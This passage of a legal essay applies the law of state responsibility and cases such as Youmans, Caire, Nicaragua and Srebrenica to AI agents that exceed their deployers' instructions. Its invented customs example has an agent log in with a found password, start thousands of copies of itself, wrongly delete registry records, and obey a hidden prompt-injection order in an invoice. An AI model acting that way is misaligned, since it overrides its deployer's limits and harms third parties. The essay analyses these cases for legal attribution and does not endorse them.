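# Who answers when an autonomous agent exceeds its deployer's instructions

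## How a state comes to answer for an act, and how an AI agent can exceed its instructions

State responsibility is the branch of international law that determines when a state has committed a wrong and what it then owes. A state acts through ministers, soldiers and clerks, and sometimes through contractors or militias outside its ranks. Lawyers have argued since the nineteenth century about the legal consequences when one of these people does something that nobody ordered or that a superior had forbidden. Governments and companies now also give work to AI agents, which are AI systems that receive a goal and choose and carry out their own steps towards it. These agents sometimes take steps that nobody asked for. Whether rules developed for disobedient people can settle who answers for the harm depends first on what those rules require.

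### Attribution and breach

The rules are in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which lawyers usually call the Articles on State Responsibility. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when an action or failure to act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is the legal step by which conduct counts as the state's, and it is separate from the question of breach. If a police officer arrests a foreign ambassador, the arrest is the state's act because the officer is an official on duty, and it is a breach because states owe ambassadors immunity from arrest. If the same officer arrests a local burglar, the arrest is still attributable to the state but breaches no international obligation.

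A state that has committed a wrongful act must end it if it is continuing, give assurances against repetition if circumstances require them, and make full reparation for the injury. The injured state may also take countermeasures, which means temporarily withholding performance of its own obligations towards the wrongdoer.

Fault is not a general condition of state responsibility. The International Law Commission's official commentary, *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), says that unless the particular obligation requires a mental element, "it is only the act of a State that matters". Genocide, for example, requires an intent to destroy a group, so a killing may be the state's own act and still not be genocide. Other obligations require only reasonable care, which international lawyers call due diligence. The International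 Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, applied that standard in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. According to the Court, a state is not responsible merely because significant harm occurred, but it is responsible if it failed to take all the measures within its power to prevent that harm.

A state that runs an AI agent usually cannot defend itself by showing that nobody intended the act, and showing that nobody could have foreseen it is a defence only to some claims. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Partnership on AI post on Just Security, is more lenient. It says that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harms and not for the actions of agents, which may be unpredictable. That view fits duties of due diligence but is too broad as an account of the Articles, which leave the standard of fault to each obligation and contain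 no general requirement of foreseeability. The Articles do contain a narrow excuse, force majeure, which applies when an unforeseen event beyond the state's control makes it materially impossible to perform the obligation. A state loses the excuse if its own conduct helped to cause the situation or if it had assumed the risk, and a government that chose to deploy an agent would probably struggle to show that it had done neither.

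### Why courts follow a text that is not a treaty

The International Law Commission is a body of legal experts that writes down and develops international law under the UN General Assembly. Five successive rapporteurs led its work on state responsibility between 1955 and 2001. According to a later United Nations report, the Assembly took note of the resulting Articles in resolution 56/83, annexed their text, commended them to governments and left their future adoption open. It did not turn them into a treaty.

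The General Assembly has not yet decided whether there should be a convention on state responsibility. The United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, a summary of the debate of October and November 2025, records that several delegations favoured a convention, while others feared that negotiation would upset a careful balance. The Assembly passed its latest resolution on the subject on 15 December 2025 (number 80/159 in the United Nations' *Resolutions and decisions adopted by the General Assembly*) and will return to the question in 2028.

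Courts apply the Articles anyway because of custom. A general practice that states follow out of a sense of legal duty binds them without a treaty, and where an article records such a practice, the practice itself binds them. In its climate opinion, the ICJ said only that the Articles reflect custom "in many respects". The United Kingdom's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2025), a statement to the Assembly's legal committee, describes the text as part codification and part proposal, and notes that states still disagree about how much of it is custom. Bordin (2014) discusses the paradox that a non-binding text has so much authority, and warns that a new rule in it may pass for an existing one.

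The International Court of Justice has called it a well-established rule of customary law that the conduct of a state's organs is the conduct of the state. The law is much less settled for people who are not part of the state, and international courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have over such people to answer for their conduct.

### Routes to attribution

By default, international law does not attribute private conduct to a state. The International Law Commission observed that international law could, in theory, attribute to a state everything that its nationals and companies do. The law stops short of this partly to limit responsibility to conduct that engages the state as an organisation and partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. Conduct is therefore attributed to a state only on specific grounds, five of which matter for AI agents.

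| Article | Whose conduct | When it is the state's act | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | State organs, such as ministries, armies and courts | When they act in that capacity | A customs officer seizes a cargo |
| 5 | Other bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority | When they exercise that authority | A private firm inspects cargo under statutory powers |
| 7 | The same organs and bodies | Even if they exceed their authority or disobey, so long as they act in their official capacity | The officer seizes a cargo that the minister had ordered released |
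| 8 | Private persons or groups | When they in fact act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control | An investigator copies a trader's files at the ministry's request |
| 11 | Anyone | When the state adopts it as its own, and only as far as the state does so | The government takes over and keeps goods that vigilantes seized |

The remaining routes cover state organs lent to another state, people who step in when the authorities have collapsed, and rebels who win. A state does not answer for conduct that no route covers, unless it has given some special undertaking.

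Under Article 4 in the table, a government is still responsible for a body that in truth acts as one of its organs, even if it denies that body official status. Article 5 covers only the use of governmental power, so if a railway has police powers, its policing is the state's act but its ticket sales are not. Under Article 11, a state adopts conduct by clearly accepting responsibility for it, and verbal approval is not enough. This can include conduct that the state had tried to prevent and deeply regretted, so a government could use Article 11 to answer voluntarily for an agent that ran out of control.

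Under Articles 7 and 8, whether a state answers for an act that went against its instructions can depend on whether the person who acted was part of the state, outside it, or outside it but under its control. Claims commissions worked out the rule in Article 7, known as the ultra vires rule, in cases about soldiers who disobeyed orders. A state is responsible for an official's conduct despite its contrary instructions, even if he manifestly exceeded his powers and other parts of the government have disowned him. The only exception is conduct so far removed from official functions that it amounts to private conduct. Article 8 deals with people who are not organs of the state. A state that gives them lawful instructions in general "does not assume the risk", in the words of the International Law Commission, that they will carry them out unlawfully. If they go too far, the test is whether the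 conduct was "really incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it". But if they acted under the state's effective control, their acts remain attributable to it even if they ignored particular instructions, which is close to the rule for officials.

### AI agents and the parties behind them

*Mind The Gap* (2026) quotes Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi, who define AI agents as systems that a person can instruct in natural language and that "then act autonomously", pursuing difficult goals without detailed further instruction. In practice, an agent differs from a chatbot in having access to tools. It can search the web, send messages, use other programs, and write and run its own code, so a mistake may delete a file or crash a server rather than just produce a wrong answer. Much of this happens online, where damage easily crosses borders.

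Several parties have a part in what any agent does. The developer trained the model it runs on. The deployer is the state, body or company that puts it to work. The user makes a particular request, and may be the deployer's employee or a member of the public. One company can fill more than one of these roles. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies of agents that caused trouble, adds the makers of the framework, the software that connects a model to its tools. It includes them because in one case they had given the agent unrestricted access to a computer's command line. The paper leaves open which of these parties is at fault, and finds that responsibility is even more diffuse when agents trigger one another's actions.

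An AI agent cannot itself answer for what it does. As *Operational Agency* (2026) explains, an agent's independence hides the human choices behind it, while its lack of legal personality prevents it from bearing responsibility, so if anyone answers, it must be someone behind the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) starts from the premise that an agent generally acts for some legal person, meaning a human being or body that can hold rights and duties. On this view, the hard part is establishing who that person is and what authority the agent had for every act, as fast as the agent works and with evidence that a court can use. International tribunals have long required something similar. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal required a claimant to identify "with reasonable certainty the actors and their association with the State", and doing so for an AI agent probably requires logs.

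Of these parties, the deployer is most like a state in relation to its soldiers, because it picks the task, writes the instructions and decides how closely to watch the agent.

### Four ways to exceed instructions

An agent exceeds its instructions when it does something its deployer neither asked for nor permitted. Quite different kinds of failure fit this description, and an invented case helps to separate them. A customs ministry runs an agent that looks for importers who understate the value of their goods. The agent compares import declarations with a neighbouring state's export registry, a government database with a public search page. On four occasions something goes wrong, and each time the registry fails and the neighbour's exporters cannot ship for two days. We assume that a state whose officials did this would breach its duty to respect its neighbour's sovereignty.

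On the first occasion, the agent breaks an express prohibition. The ministry has told it to use only the public search page. When it cannot find a record there, it logs in with a password it came across in an old email, and a change it makes inside the system crashes the registry.

In the second failure, the agent uses a method nobody considered. The ministry set no limit on the number of searches, because no official imagined one was necessary. To finish by morning, the agent starts several thousand copies of itself, and their searches overwhelm the registry.

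Some weeks later an official tells the agent to remove the duplicates, meaning those in the ministry's own spreadsheet. Because a data-sharing agreement allows the agent to correct entries in the registry, it mistakenly interprets the order as referring to the registry and deletes records that the whole system depends on.

In the last case, an outsider hijacks the agent through what security researchers call prompt injection. A smuggler attaches an invoice to a declaration and includes in the invoice an order that human readers can't see. The agent treats the order as an instruction from the ministry and wipes the smuggler's entries, along with the index the registry needs to run.

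If a human customs officer had done what the agent did, Article 7 would cover the forbidden login almost word for word, because the officer contravened instructions while on duty. The flood of searches and the mistaken deletion are, if anything, easier to attribute, because the officer was trying to do the job and the rule does not depend on fault. The hijack is harder to attribute. The nearest case in the commentary is a footnote about an official who takes a bribe. The International Law Commission would use Article 7 to settle what that official's state owes to third parties, and if another state paid the bribe, that state is responsible as well. An officer deceived by a forged order may be a closer parallel to the agent, since a corrupt official knows whose orders he is betraying.

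The results are different for a private contractor in the same position. The forbidden login seems attributable only to the contractor, unless the ministry had effective control of the operation. The excessive searching seems incidental to the mission, and the mistaken deletion probably is too. An act that serves only a smuggler is hard to connect with the mission at all.

Under Article 7, the ministry's prohibition makes no difference to attribution, but the International Law Commission accepted that disregard of instructions can be relevant to whether there was a breach. If the obligation is one of due diligence, a clear prohibition that the ministry backed with monitoring is evidence of care. The prohibition is unlikely to help the state if the obligation simply forbids the result.

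An AI agent is neither an officer nor a contractor, and lawyers dispute whether its act can be an act of a state. The International Law Commission traced every act of a state to something that "a human being or group" did or failed to do. If a machine's act can qualify, or if it counts as the act of the officials who switched the machine on, the next question is which of the four kinds of excess each rule makes the deployer answer for: breaking a prohibition, using means the deployer had not considered, misreading the goal or being hijacked.

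### When the deployer is a company

If a freight insurer ran the same agent, none of these rules would apply to it directly. The Articles cover only the responsibility of states, and Just Security treats companies as outside international law altogether, with only voluntary commitments on human rights. The insurer's conduct would not ordinarily be attributed to its home state either. That holds even if the state owns the insurer, unless the insurer exercises governmental authority or the state uses its control to bring about the particular result. Otherwise, the home state could answer only for any failure of its own to regulate the insurer with due diligence.

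For private deployers, the rules can therefore serve only as an analogy, with the company in place of the state and the agent in place of the soldier or militia. The analogy shows who would bear the loss under a given rule, but not what a court would order, because a court hearing a claim against a company would ordinarily apply domestic law.

The domestic law of agency, which governs people who act for others, comes close to Article 7. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that a principal, the person on whose behalf an agent acts, is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. The International Law Commission likewise reduced Article 7 to whether officials were acting with apparent authority. Agency law fits AI agents only by analogy, since scholars seem to agree that they are not agents in the common-law sense. Apparent authority also suits a victim who dealt with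 the agent and relied on the authority it seemed to have, whereas the exporters in the customs example never dealt with the agent.

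## Youmans and Caire: soldiers who disobeyed orders

The ultra vires rule in Article 7 grew out of claims that governments brought on behalf of citizens injured abroad. Two of the leading decisions concern Mexican soldiers who killed foreigners without being ordered to. In the earlier case, the soldiers had orders to protect the people they killed.

### Youmans: troops sent to stop a riot

According to the General Claims Commission's *Thomas H. Youmans (U.S.A.) v. United Mexican States* (1926), a labourer in Angangueo, Mexico, quarrelled over about twelve cents in wages on 14 March 1880 with John Connelly, an American engineer managing the construction of a tunnel. The labourer came back with companions, threw stones and approached Connelly with a machete. Connelly fired into the air and went indoors, and when the labourer tried to follow, Connelly shot him in the legs. About a thousand people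 eventually surrounded the house, where two other Americans, Henry Youmans and George Arnold, were with Connelly. Connelly tried to surrender to the authorities, but the crowd drove him back inside.

The mayor went to the house and could not calm the crowd, so he ordered a lieutenant to take troops there, put down the riot and end the attack. The soldiers instead opened fire on the house and killed Arnold. Rioters then set the roof alight, and soldiers and rioters killed Connelly and Youmans as they came out. An American consul general, who investigated a year later without revealing his position, concluded that probably nobody would have died without the troops. The American minister in Mexico City reported that the lieutenant and his men had confessed, and that their excuse was that they feared the mob's revenge if they acted otherwise.

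The United States decided in 1882 not to press the matter for the time being. Decades later it brought a claim on behalf of Youmans's son before the General Claims Commission, which arbitrated claims between the United States and Mexico. Mexico denied that soldiers had taken part and maintained that it had pursued the culprits diligently. It also argued that, even if the soldiers were guilty, it should not answer for ten men and an officer who had violated an order to protect the Americans.

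The General Claims Commission rejected that defence with an argument that runs as follows:

1. Armies have rules against injuring people without cause, looting and wanton destruction.
2. Soldiers who do these things therefore "always act in disobedience of some rules laid down by superior authority".
3. Suppose that disobedience were enough to turn a soldier's act into a private one.
4. No state would then ever be liable for such an act by its soldiers.
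5. But tribunals had repeatedly ordered compensation for such acts, for example when troops under a colonel stole property. Disobedience therefore cannot be enough.

Mexico had also cited a League of Nations text under which a state is not responsible for an official who acts outside his competence. The commissioners took "competence" to mean the subjects that domestic law allows an official to deal with. On Mexico's wider reading, no one could hold a state responsible for an official's wrongful act, since no official has the competence to commit one.

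This argument shows that disobedience does not excuse a state, but it leaves open which acts count as the state's. The commissioners accepted that governments do not answer for malicious acts that soldiers commit in a private capacity, so they needed a reason to treat these killings differently. Their reason was that the soldiers were on duty, with a commanding officer present and supervising them. The argument also relies on standing rules, whereas the mayor had given a specific order that same day. But if specific orders counted for more, a government could escape liability by repeating its standing rules as a fresh order before every operation.

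The United States had asked for $50,000, and the commissioners awarded $20,000 without interest. They also found that Mexico had not done enough to punish the culprits. The mob had numbered a thousand or more, but prosecutors brought proceedings against about twenty-nine people and police arrested eighteen. Courts sentenced five to death and later reduced the sentences. By then, one of the five had died and the others had left town.

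That second finding complicates the use of Youmans as a precedent. In *Quatrième rapport sur la responsabilité des États*, Ago (1972), the International Law Commission's rapporteur on the subject, warned that a state may have had to pay because other officials failed to prevent or punish the wrong. If so, the payment is not evidence that the disobedient act itself is attributable to the state. The single sum in Youmans covered both grounds. But the commissioners also wrote that the troops' part in the murders imposed "a direct responsibility" on Mexico, so the case probably still supports attributing disobedient acts to the state.

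### Caire: officers who wanted money

Jean-Baptiste Caire was a French national in Mexico during the revolution. In December 1914 a major and a captain from the brigade of Tomás Urbina, a general on Pancho Villa's side, repeatedly demanded money from him. He refused, and with the help of a few privates they took him to a barracks and shot him. A French-Mexican claims commission decided the case on 7 June 1929. According to the *Jean-Baptiste Caire Case* (1930), a published summary, the commission also dealt with how to measure damages for a murder.

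Caire was in some ways a harder case than Youmans, because nobody had sent the officers to Caire's house, and they look like robbers in uniform. The question was whether Mexico had to answer for soldiers who acted without orders, or against their commanders' wishes, and for purposes unrelated to the revolution.

The opinion, which *Case Digest* (2023) reproduces in English, starts from what it calls objective responsibility, meaning that a state may have to answer for its officials even if it was not itself at fault. It concedes that this is odd under domestic law, where an act beyond an official's powers is ordinarily not an act of the state. The international rule is different because foreign governments would otherwise have to work out another country's internal division of powers before they knew whether they had a claim, which would make relations between states too complicated and insecure.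 The opinion quotes the jurist Maurice Bourquin, who based the state's responsibility in such cases on "an idea of guarantee".

The guarantee applies only if the officials acted "at least to all appearances as competent officials or organs" or used powers or methods that belong to their position. The two officers easily met this condition. They behaved as officers throughout, held Caire in a barracks, and used means they had only because of their rank. The commission doubted whether they had exceeded their powers at all. It also said that Mexico would be responsible even if their superiors had issued a counter-order, which answers the question about specific orders that Youmans had left open.

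The words "or else" matter because the two grounds, appearance and means, protect different victims. A trader who hands over goods to a man in customs uniform has relied on an appearance of authority. Caire probably had not, and could hardly have mistaken what was happening for lawful taxation. According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 1304th meeting* (1975), the French member Paul Reuter noted that the award stressed the officers' physical means of constraint rather than their legal powers. He compared it to cases in which officials had stopped foreign motorists and demanded money without giving a receipt. A driver may know that such a demand is illegal and still be unable to refuse. The means ground could also help victims who never see the wrongdoer, such as the exporters whose registry the customs ministry's AI agent crashed.

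### Where official conduct ends

A state is not responsible for every act of its soldiers and police officers. The commission in Caire excluded an act that "had no connexion with the official function" and was really the act of a private individual. An off-duty officer who hits a neighbour in a quarrel over a fence would be a clear example.

The Mallén case of 1927 shows that one of an official's acts can be attributable to the state while another is not. The same General Claims Commission heard it, this time with Mexico as the claimant. A deputy constable in Texas had attacked a Mexican consul twice. As the International Law Commission describes the award, he acted in a private capacity the first time and in his official capacity, though abusively, the second time, so only the second attack was attributable to the United States. The attacker and the victim were the same both times, so the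 constable's use of his office explains the different results, rather than his employment or his hostility to the consul.

The same problem arises in investment disputes. Viñuales (2021), in *Attribution of Conduct to States in Investment Arbitration*, writes that an organ's act need not be governmental in nature to be attributable to the state. If a ministry breaks international law while buying equipment, its conduct is attributable even though any company might have made the purchase. If a private body with delegated powers did the same, its conduct would not be attributable, because the act is commercial. Viñuales treats corruption as a difficult case, because an official who sells a decision serves himself but can do so only in an official capacity.

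A tribunal has to decide whether a single outrageous act was official or private, but it can sometimes avoid that question when abuses are repeated. The International Law Commission considers that a government ought to have stepped in if abuses recurred so often that it must have noticed them, or should have. Suppose that border guards have been robbing travellers after their shifts for a year. Whether each robbery was official or private may no longer matter, because their superiors' failure to stop them is itself conduct of the state.

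### From the awards to Article 7

Youmans and Caire were only part of what settled the matter. Nineteenth-century tribunals had followed no consistent principle. In an 1898 opinion on a dispute between Italy and Peru, Spain argued for a broad rule because there would usually be "no practical way of proving" whether an agent had acted on orders. The United States had stated the rule more narrowly in 1885, saying that a government was not liable for agents who acted outside both their real and their apparent authority. The International Law Commission thinks the two versions probably had the same effect. By 1930, most of the governments that answered a questionnaire for a conference in The Hague preferred the broad one. For armies at war, the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, makes each party responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of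 its armed forces".

The Commission still disagreed about how far the rule should go when it debated a draft in May 1975. Ago had proposed an exception for conduct that was wholly foreign to an organ's specific functions or manifestly beyond its powers. The exception had some justification, because if anyone could see that an official had no authority, foreign states would not have to study domestic law to find out, and the practical reason in Caire would no longer apply.

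Several members objected to the exception. Richard Kearney, the American member, asked what would have happened to the Youmans claim under such a text, since killing the civilians whom soldiers have come to protect might well be "wholly foreign" to an army's functions. A worse crime would have given the state a better defence. He also mentioned a naval captain who had shelled a place in a neutral country on his own initiative. Nikolai Ushakov, the Soviet member, described a head of state who orders an attack that the constitution plainly forbids him to order. Nobody would accept that the resulting war was his private act.

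The final text of 2001 omits the exception for manifest excess. Under Article 7, the conduct of an organ, or of a body with governmental powers, is an act of the state as long as the organ or body "acts in that capacity, even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions". The International Law Commission explains this as a question of apparent authority and quotes the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which asked whether the people concerned were "cloaked with governmental authority". The Commission also calls Caire a definitive formulation of the modern rule, so "apparent" probably does not mean that the victim must have been deceived.

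Human rights courts have also adopted the rule. In Velásquez Rodríguez (1988), about a forced disappearance in Honduras, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that the breach was "independent of whether the organ or official has contravened provisions of internal law". A state answers for what its agents do or fail to do in their official capacity, even when they act outside their authority. Bourquin had defended the rule as a convenience for foreign governments, but the victim of a human rights violation is often a citizen of the state that committed it, so there may be no foreign government involved. The better explanation in those cases is that the victim had no way to resist people who were using the state's power.

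### The state as insurer

One objection to the rule is that it makes a state the insurer of its officials. The mayor of Angangueo went to the house in person, and when that failed he sent troops with the right order. It is hard to say what else he should have done, yet the soldiers' conduct was still attributable to Mexico. For any given killing, a government that selects its soldiers well, trains them and forbids abuses bears the same responsibility as one that does none of this. The commission in Caire came close to conceding the objection when it used the word "guarantee".

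The complaint also has a political version. Alfredo Martínez Moreno, the member from El Salvador, reminded the International Law Commission in 1975 that Latin American writers had long had reservations about such rules. Claims on behalf of foreigners had often come with threats and sometimes with violence, as in the bombardment of Maracaibo. He supported the rule anyway, but wanted the draft to take account of the region's laws, which among other things required foreigners to try the local courts first.

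Reuter replied that any other rule would abolish state responsibility. A state could only act lawfully, because its officials' unlawful acts would never count as its own. This argument goes too far, as does the similar one in Youmans. Without the rule, a state could still answer for wrongs that its government had ordered and for failing to prevent or punish other wrongs. A middle position is also possible, in which a state pays for disobedient soldiers only if their superiors were careless.

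Mohammed Bedjaoui, the Algerian member, gave a better reason to reject it. A claimant who had to prove that an official acted on instructions would face a *probatio diabolica*, a proof that is practically impossible to supply, because the government being sued holds the evidence. He observed that states readily attribute acts to each other as claimants and deny everything as respondents. His point concerned proof of orders, but it applies almost as well to proof of carelessness, because a dead engineer's son in another country would find it hard to show how a lieutenant's superiors had trained and supervised him.

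Kearney and the Norwegian member, Edvard Hambro, gave a reason that does not depend on evidence. Armies and police forces can do harm because the state has given them the means. Hambro said of Youmans that an individual is powerless in front of soldiers under an officer's command and may lose his life if he protests. If neither the victim nor the government was at fault, somebody still has to bear the loss, and it seems fairer to put it on the government, which issued the rifles and had the power to take them back. This argument would not support liability for the constable's first attack on the consul, which had nothing to do with his office.

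The complaint is partly right. The state does insure others against what its officials do in their official capacity, and having taken care is no defence to attribution, although fewer abuses still mean fewer claims to pay. But "insurer" overstates the state's liability. The attributed act must also breach an international obligation, and the International Law Commission says that a victim who has a local remedy for the unauthorised act must try it before an international claim can proceed.

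### People outside the state

The most important limit on Article 7 is that it applies only to state organs, bodies that exercise governmental authority, and organs on loan from another state (commentary, paragraph 9). The International Law Commission deals separately with unauthorised acts by anyone else, including the private persons and groups covered by Article 8.

Ago had explained the reason in a footnote three decades earlier. A private person has no official competence to exceed. He is connected to the state by its instruction, so if he does something the state neither instructed nor instigated, he is not acting on its behalf. An officer is connected to the state by his position, which he keeps while he disobeys. Article 8 now also recognises control as a connection, so Ago's footnote no longer fully covers private persons, but the contrast still explains why disobedience has such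 different effects in the two cases.

Ushakov doubted that the rule should extend to bodies outside the structure of the state, even if they exercised governmental powers. In his view, they acted as private persons when they exceeded their authority, and the state was responsible only for failing to prevent it. The Commission did not adopt this view, so a state can be responsible under Article 7 when a private prison company's guards beat a detainee against the company's orders.

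Mexico might not have been responsible for the shooting in Youmans if the men who fired had been private individuals. Suppose that the mayor had no troops and asked a group of armed miners to protect the Americans, and that the miners fired on the house, causing the same deaths. The miners were not part of the state, and if the mayor had given them no governmental powers, Article 7 would not apply. They had no instruction to shoot at the Americans, and attacking the people they were supposed to protect seems clearly to go beyond the mission. Mexico would therefore answer for the shooting itself only if it had effective control of the miners' operation. It could still be liable for its own failure to protect the victims or punish the killers.

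## Nicaragua and Srebrenica: the effective-control test

The effective-control test, which the example of the armed miners depends on, comes from *Nicaragua v. United States*, a case about a far larger private force. The International Court of Justice (1986) had to decide whether the United States was responsible for the actions of the contras, rebels it had paid and armed to fight the Sandinista government of Nicaragua. The Court used the same test in 2007, when Bosnia argued that Serbia had committed genocide at Srebrenica.

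### The contras and their sponsor

Small bands of rebels, mainly former soldiers of the Somoza government that fell in 1979, were active before the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) began to support them in 1981. A Nicaraguan commander told the International Court of Justice that these early bands mostly stole cattle and killed civilians near the border. According to press reports, the force grew from about 500 men in December 1981 to 12,000 in November 1983.

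Edgar Chamorro, a former political leader of the FDN, one of the two main contra groups, described this support in an affidavit. The CIA chose or approved the group's leaders and paid their salaries. It delivered rifles, mortars, uniforms and boots, trained the men, and passed on intelligence about government troops. It also gave tactical orders. In 1983 it told the FDN not to destroy farms and crops, and in 1984 to do the opposite. The United States funded military operations until 30 September 1984 and after that paid only for what Congress called humanitarian assistance.

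The Court accepted that the United States had "largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organized" the FDN, and that the contras had planned a number of operations at least in close collaboration with American advisers. It did not accept that the United States had created the contras or devised all their strategy and tactics. Nicaragua had argued that the contras were mercenaries with no real autonomy, so the United States had to answer for every killing, kidnapping and act of torture they committed.

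The judges attributed only some of the violence to the United States. Many of the attackers in the cases they attributed were Latin Americans of unidentified nationality whom American officials paid and instructed. The CIA called these attackers, who were not contras, "Unilaterally Controlled Latino Assets".

| Event | Who carried it out | The American part | An act of the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|
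| Mining of three ports, early 1984 | People in the CIA's pay | The president authorised it, and American agents gave instructions and supervised | Yes |
| Attack on oil tanks at Corinto, October 1983 | The same kind of hired men | American agents helped to plan and direct it, and supplied boats and guns | Yes |
| Air attack on Managua airport, September 1983 | Contras | The CIA had sold them the aircraft, according to a press report | No |
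| Alleged killings, kidnappings and torture of civilians | Contras | Money, arms, training and intelligence | No |

The Court found that American agents had helped to run the Corinto attack. It made no such finding about the airport attack, although both attacks may have involved American equipment. Public claims of credit made no difference to the Court's findings. According to Chamorro, the CIA told him to announce that the FDN had mined the ports, although the FDN had played no part.

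The International Law Commission later wrote that the Court had attributed the contras' own acts to the United States in certain instances. The nearest example in the judgment is a contra raid on San Juan del Norte in April 1984, supported by fire from a helicopter that allegedly came from a ship in international waters. The Court held the United States responsible for that attack without separating the raid from the covering fire, so the case gives little guidance on acts that rebels chose themselves.

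### Power over the contras and the use of it

In paragraph 109 of the judgment, the International Court of Justice asked whether the contras were so dependent on the United States, and so much under its control, that the law should treat them as an American state organ. A committee of the House of Representatives had called the contras an independent force and said that Washington could control them only by stopping the aid. The judges reasoned that the United States had the potential to control the contras because it could end their force by ending the subsidy. But they required evidence that it had actually exercised control "in all fields", and they did not find it.

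The judges also looked at what happened when the military aid stopped. The contras kept fighting, which counted against complete dependence. The judges thought the force had been completely dependent in its first years, but even for that period they could not tell how far Washington had used the resulting potential for control to direct strategy and tactics. Even complete dependence was therefore not enough to establish control. A deployer's ability to switch off an AI agent looks like the same kind of potential, though it takes effect much faster than a congressional vote to end aid.

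In paragraph 115, the Court treated the contras as outsiders and considered whether their particular acts could still be attributed to the United States. It said that American participation would be insufficient in itself, even if it were "preponderant or decisive" in financing, training and supplying the contras, selecting their targets and planning their whole operation, because the contras could well have committed the alleged abuses without American control. For those abuses to be attributed to the United States, Nicaragua had to prove that it had "effective control of the military or paramilitary operations" in which they took place.

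Target selection and planning are not enough to show effective control, which is surprising because a person who does both would ordinarily seem to be in control. The reasoning makes more sense given that Nicaragua was complaining about the murder of prisoners and civilians. A plan to attack a barracks does not include shooting the people who surrender. At Corinto the attack itself was the wrongful act, so helping to plan and direct it was much closer to controlling the wrong.

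In 1983 the CIA wrote the contras a manual on psychological operations that advised them to "neutralize" selected judges and officials and to hire professional criminals for particular jobs. Chamorro had some of the worst pages torn out before the FDN distributed it. By fourteen votes to one, the Court held that the United States had encouraged acts contrary to humanitarian law, but it found no basis for attributing any such acts to the United States. So a state that recommends a type of crime is responsible for recommending it, but not automatically for the crimes that follow.

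The United States still lost the case. The Court held that it had unlawfully intervened in another state's affairs by arming and training the contras, held it responsible for the mines and the attacks as well, and ordered it to make reparation. Varga (2020), in *Establishing State Responsibility in the Absence of Effective Government*, separates the ways in which private violence can make a state responsible. The violence may count as the state's own conduct, the state may have collaborated with the people who committed it, or the state may have failed in a duty to protect others from them. The effective-control test applies only to the first of these, so a state that lacked effective control may still owe compensation for what its officials did.

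### Who killed the men of Srebrenica

In July 1995 the army of Republika Srpska, a breakaway Serb entity in Bosnia, captured Srebrenica and killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men. The International Court of Justice (2007) found that this was genocide. Bosnia wanted the Court to hold Serbia responsible because the Yugoslav government in Belgrade had given the Bosnian Serbs money and arms throughout the war, and Serbia had to answer for that government's obligations.

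The judges first considered whether some Bosnian Serb officers were formally part of the Yugoslav army. Bosnia argued that they were, because Belgrade had paid their salaries and had handled the 1994 promotion of their commander, General Ratko Mladić. The Court disagreed. It held that a foreign salary did not determine for whom the officers acted, and that they acted on behalf of the government of Republika Srpska, whose president had appointed them to their commands.

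A body with no official status may still be a state organ in fact. The Court accepted this because a state could otherwise escape responsibility by acting through people whose independence was "purely fictitious". It turned the reasoning in paragraph 109 of *Nicaragua* into a test of complete dependence, under which the body must be a mere instrument of the state and lack any real autonomy. The Court called it exceptional to treat a body as a state organ on this basis. If a body meets the test, everything it does in that capacity counts as the state's conduct, and there is no need to prove control of each operation.

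The Court found that the Bosnian Serbs were not completely dependent on Yugoslavia. They could not have carried out their most important operations without Belgrade's support, but by July 1995 their leaders and the Yugoslav authorities disagreed about strategy. The Court treated that disagreement as evidence of a "qualified, but real, margin of independence".

This test counts disagreement as evidence, unlike the rule for soldiers, who keep their status when they disobey. A militia is connected to the state only by the facts of their relationship, and those facts change if it often acts on its own. An AI agent would be an unusual case because it may depend on its deployer more completely than any militia, since it can do nothing without computing power and access to other systems. But it also chooses its own steps, and it shows some independence when it exceeds its instructions. This is not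 equivalent to a political quarrel over war aims, and a court might well decide that a choice of means is not autonomy in the relevant sense.

After rejecting complete dependence, the International Court of Justice asked whether Belgrade had instructed the killers or had effective control of what they did. A yes would have meant that Yugoslav officials had brought about the genocide through their own orders or control, without making the Bosnian Serb army a Yugoslav organ. The Court required proof of instructions or effective control for each operation in which violations occurred. Bosnia argued that genocide consists of many acts in different places, so the judges should look at control over the whole campaign. They refused because the rules of attribution do not change with the nature of the wrong unless states have clearly agreed on a special rule. They also rejected the looser overall-control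 test, used by another tribunal in the Tadić case, because they thought it stretched the connection with the state almost to breaking point.

A Dutch research institute concluded that Belgrade knew of the planned attack on Srebrenica, and reported that two Western intelligence services believed Belgrade had helped coordinate it. According to a CIA study, Yugoslav units might have joined the battle. But neither the institute nor the CIA found evidence that Belgrade took part in the executions. The Court concluded that members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had decided to kill the men without Belgrade's instructions or effective control.

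Whether a state had control depends heavily here on where one operation ends and the next begins. The same army captured the town and killed the men within days. If the operation was the conquest of Srebrenica, a state that helped to direct the conquest might have had some control over the operation in which the killings took place. But the Court looked for control over the killings themselves. There was a factual reason to separate the two. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), the intent to destroy the group arose only after the takeover, on about 12 or 13 July.

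The same difficulty would arise with an AI agent that takes several hundred steps to complete a task. If the whole task is one operation, a deployer who sets the goal and supervises the work probably controls all of it. If each step is a separate operation, the deployer controls only the steps that somebody ordered or approved. The International Court of Justice did not explain in either judgment how finely to divide events into operations.

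Bosnia also faced a high standard of proof. The International Court of Justice requires fully conclusive evidence for charges as grave as genocide, and it applied that standard to attribution as well as to the killings. A claim about a crashed registry would presumably face a lower standard. The Court still held Serbia responsible for breaching its separate duty to try to prevent the genocide.

### What Article 8 requires

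In 2007, the Court applied the rule in Article 8, which covers people who are not part of the state but whom it instructs, directs or controls. The International Law Commission explains that instructions, direction and control are alternatives, so a claimant needs to prove only one of them.

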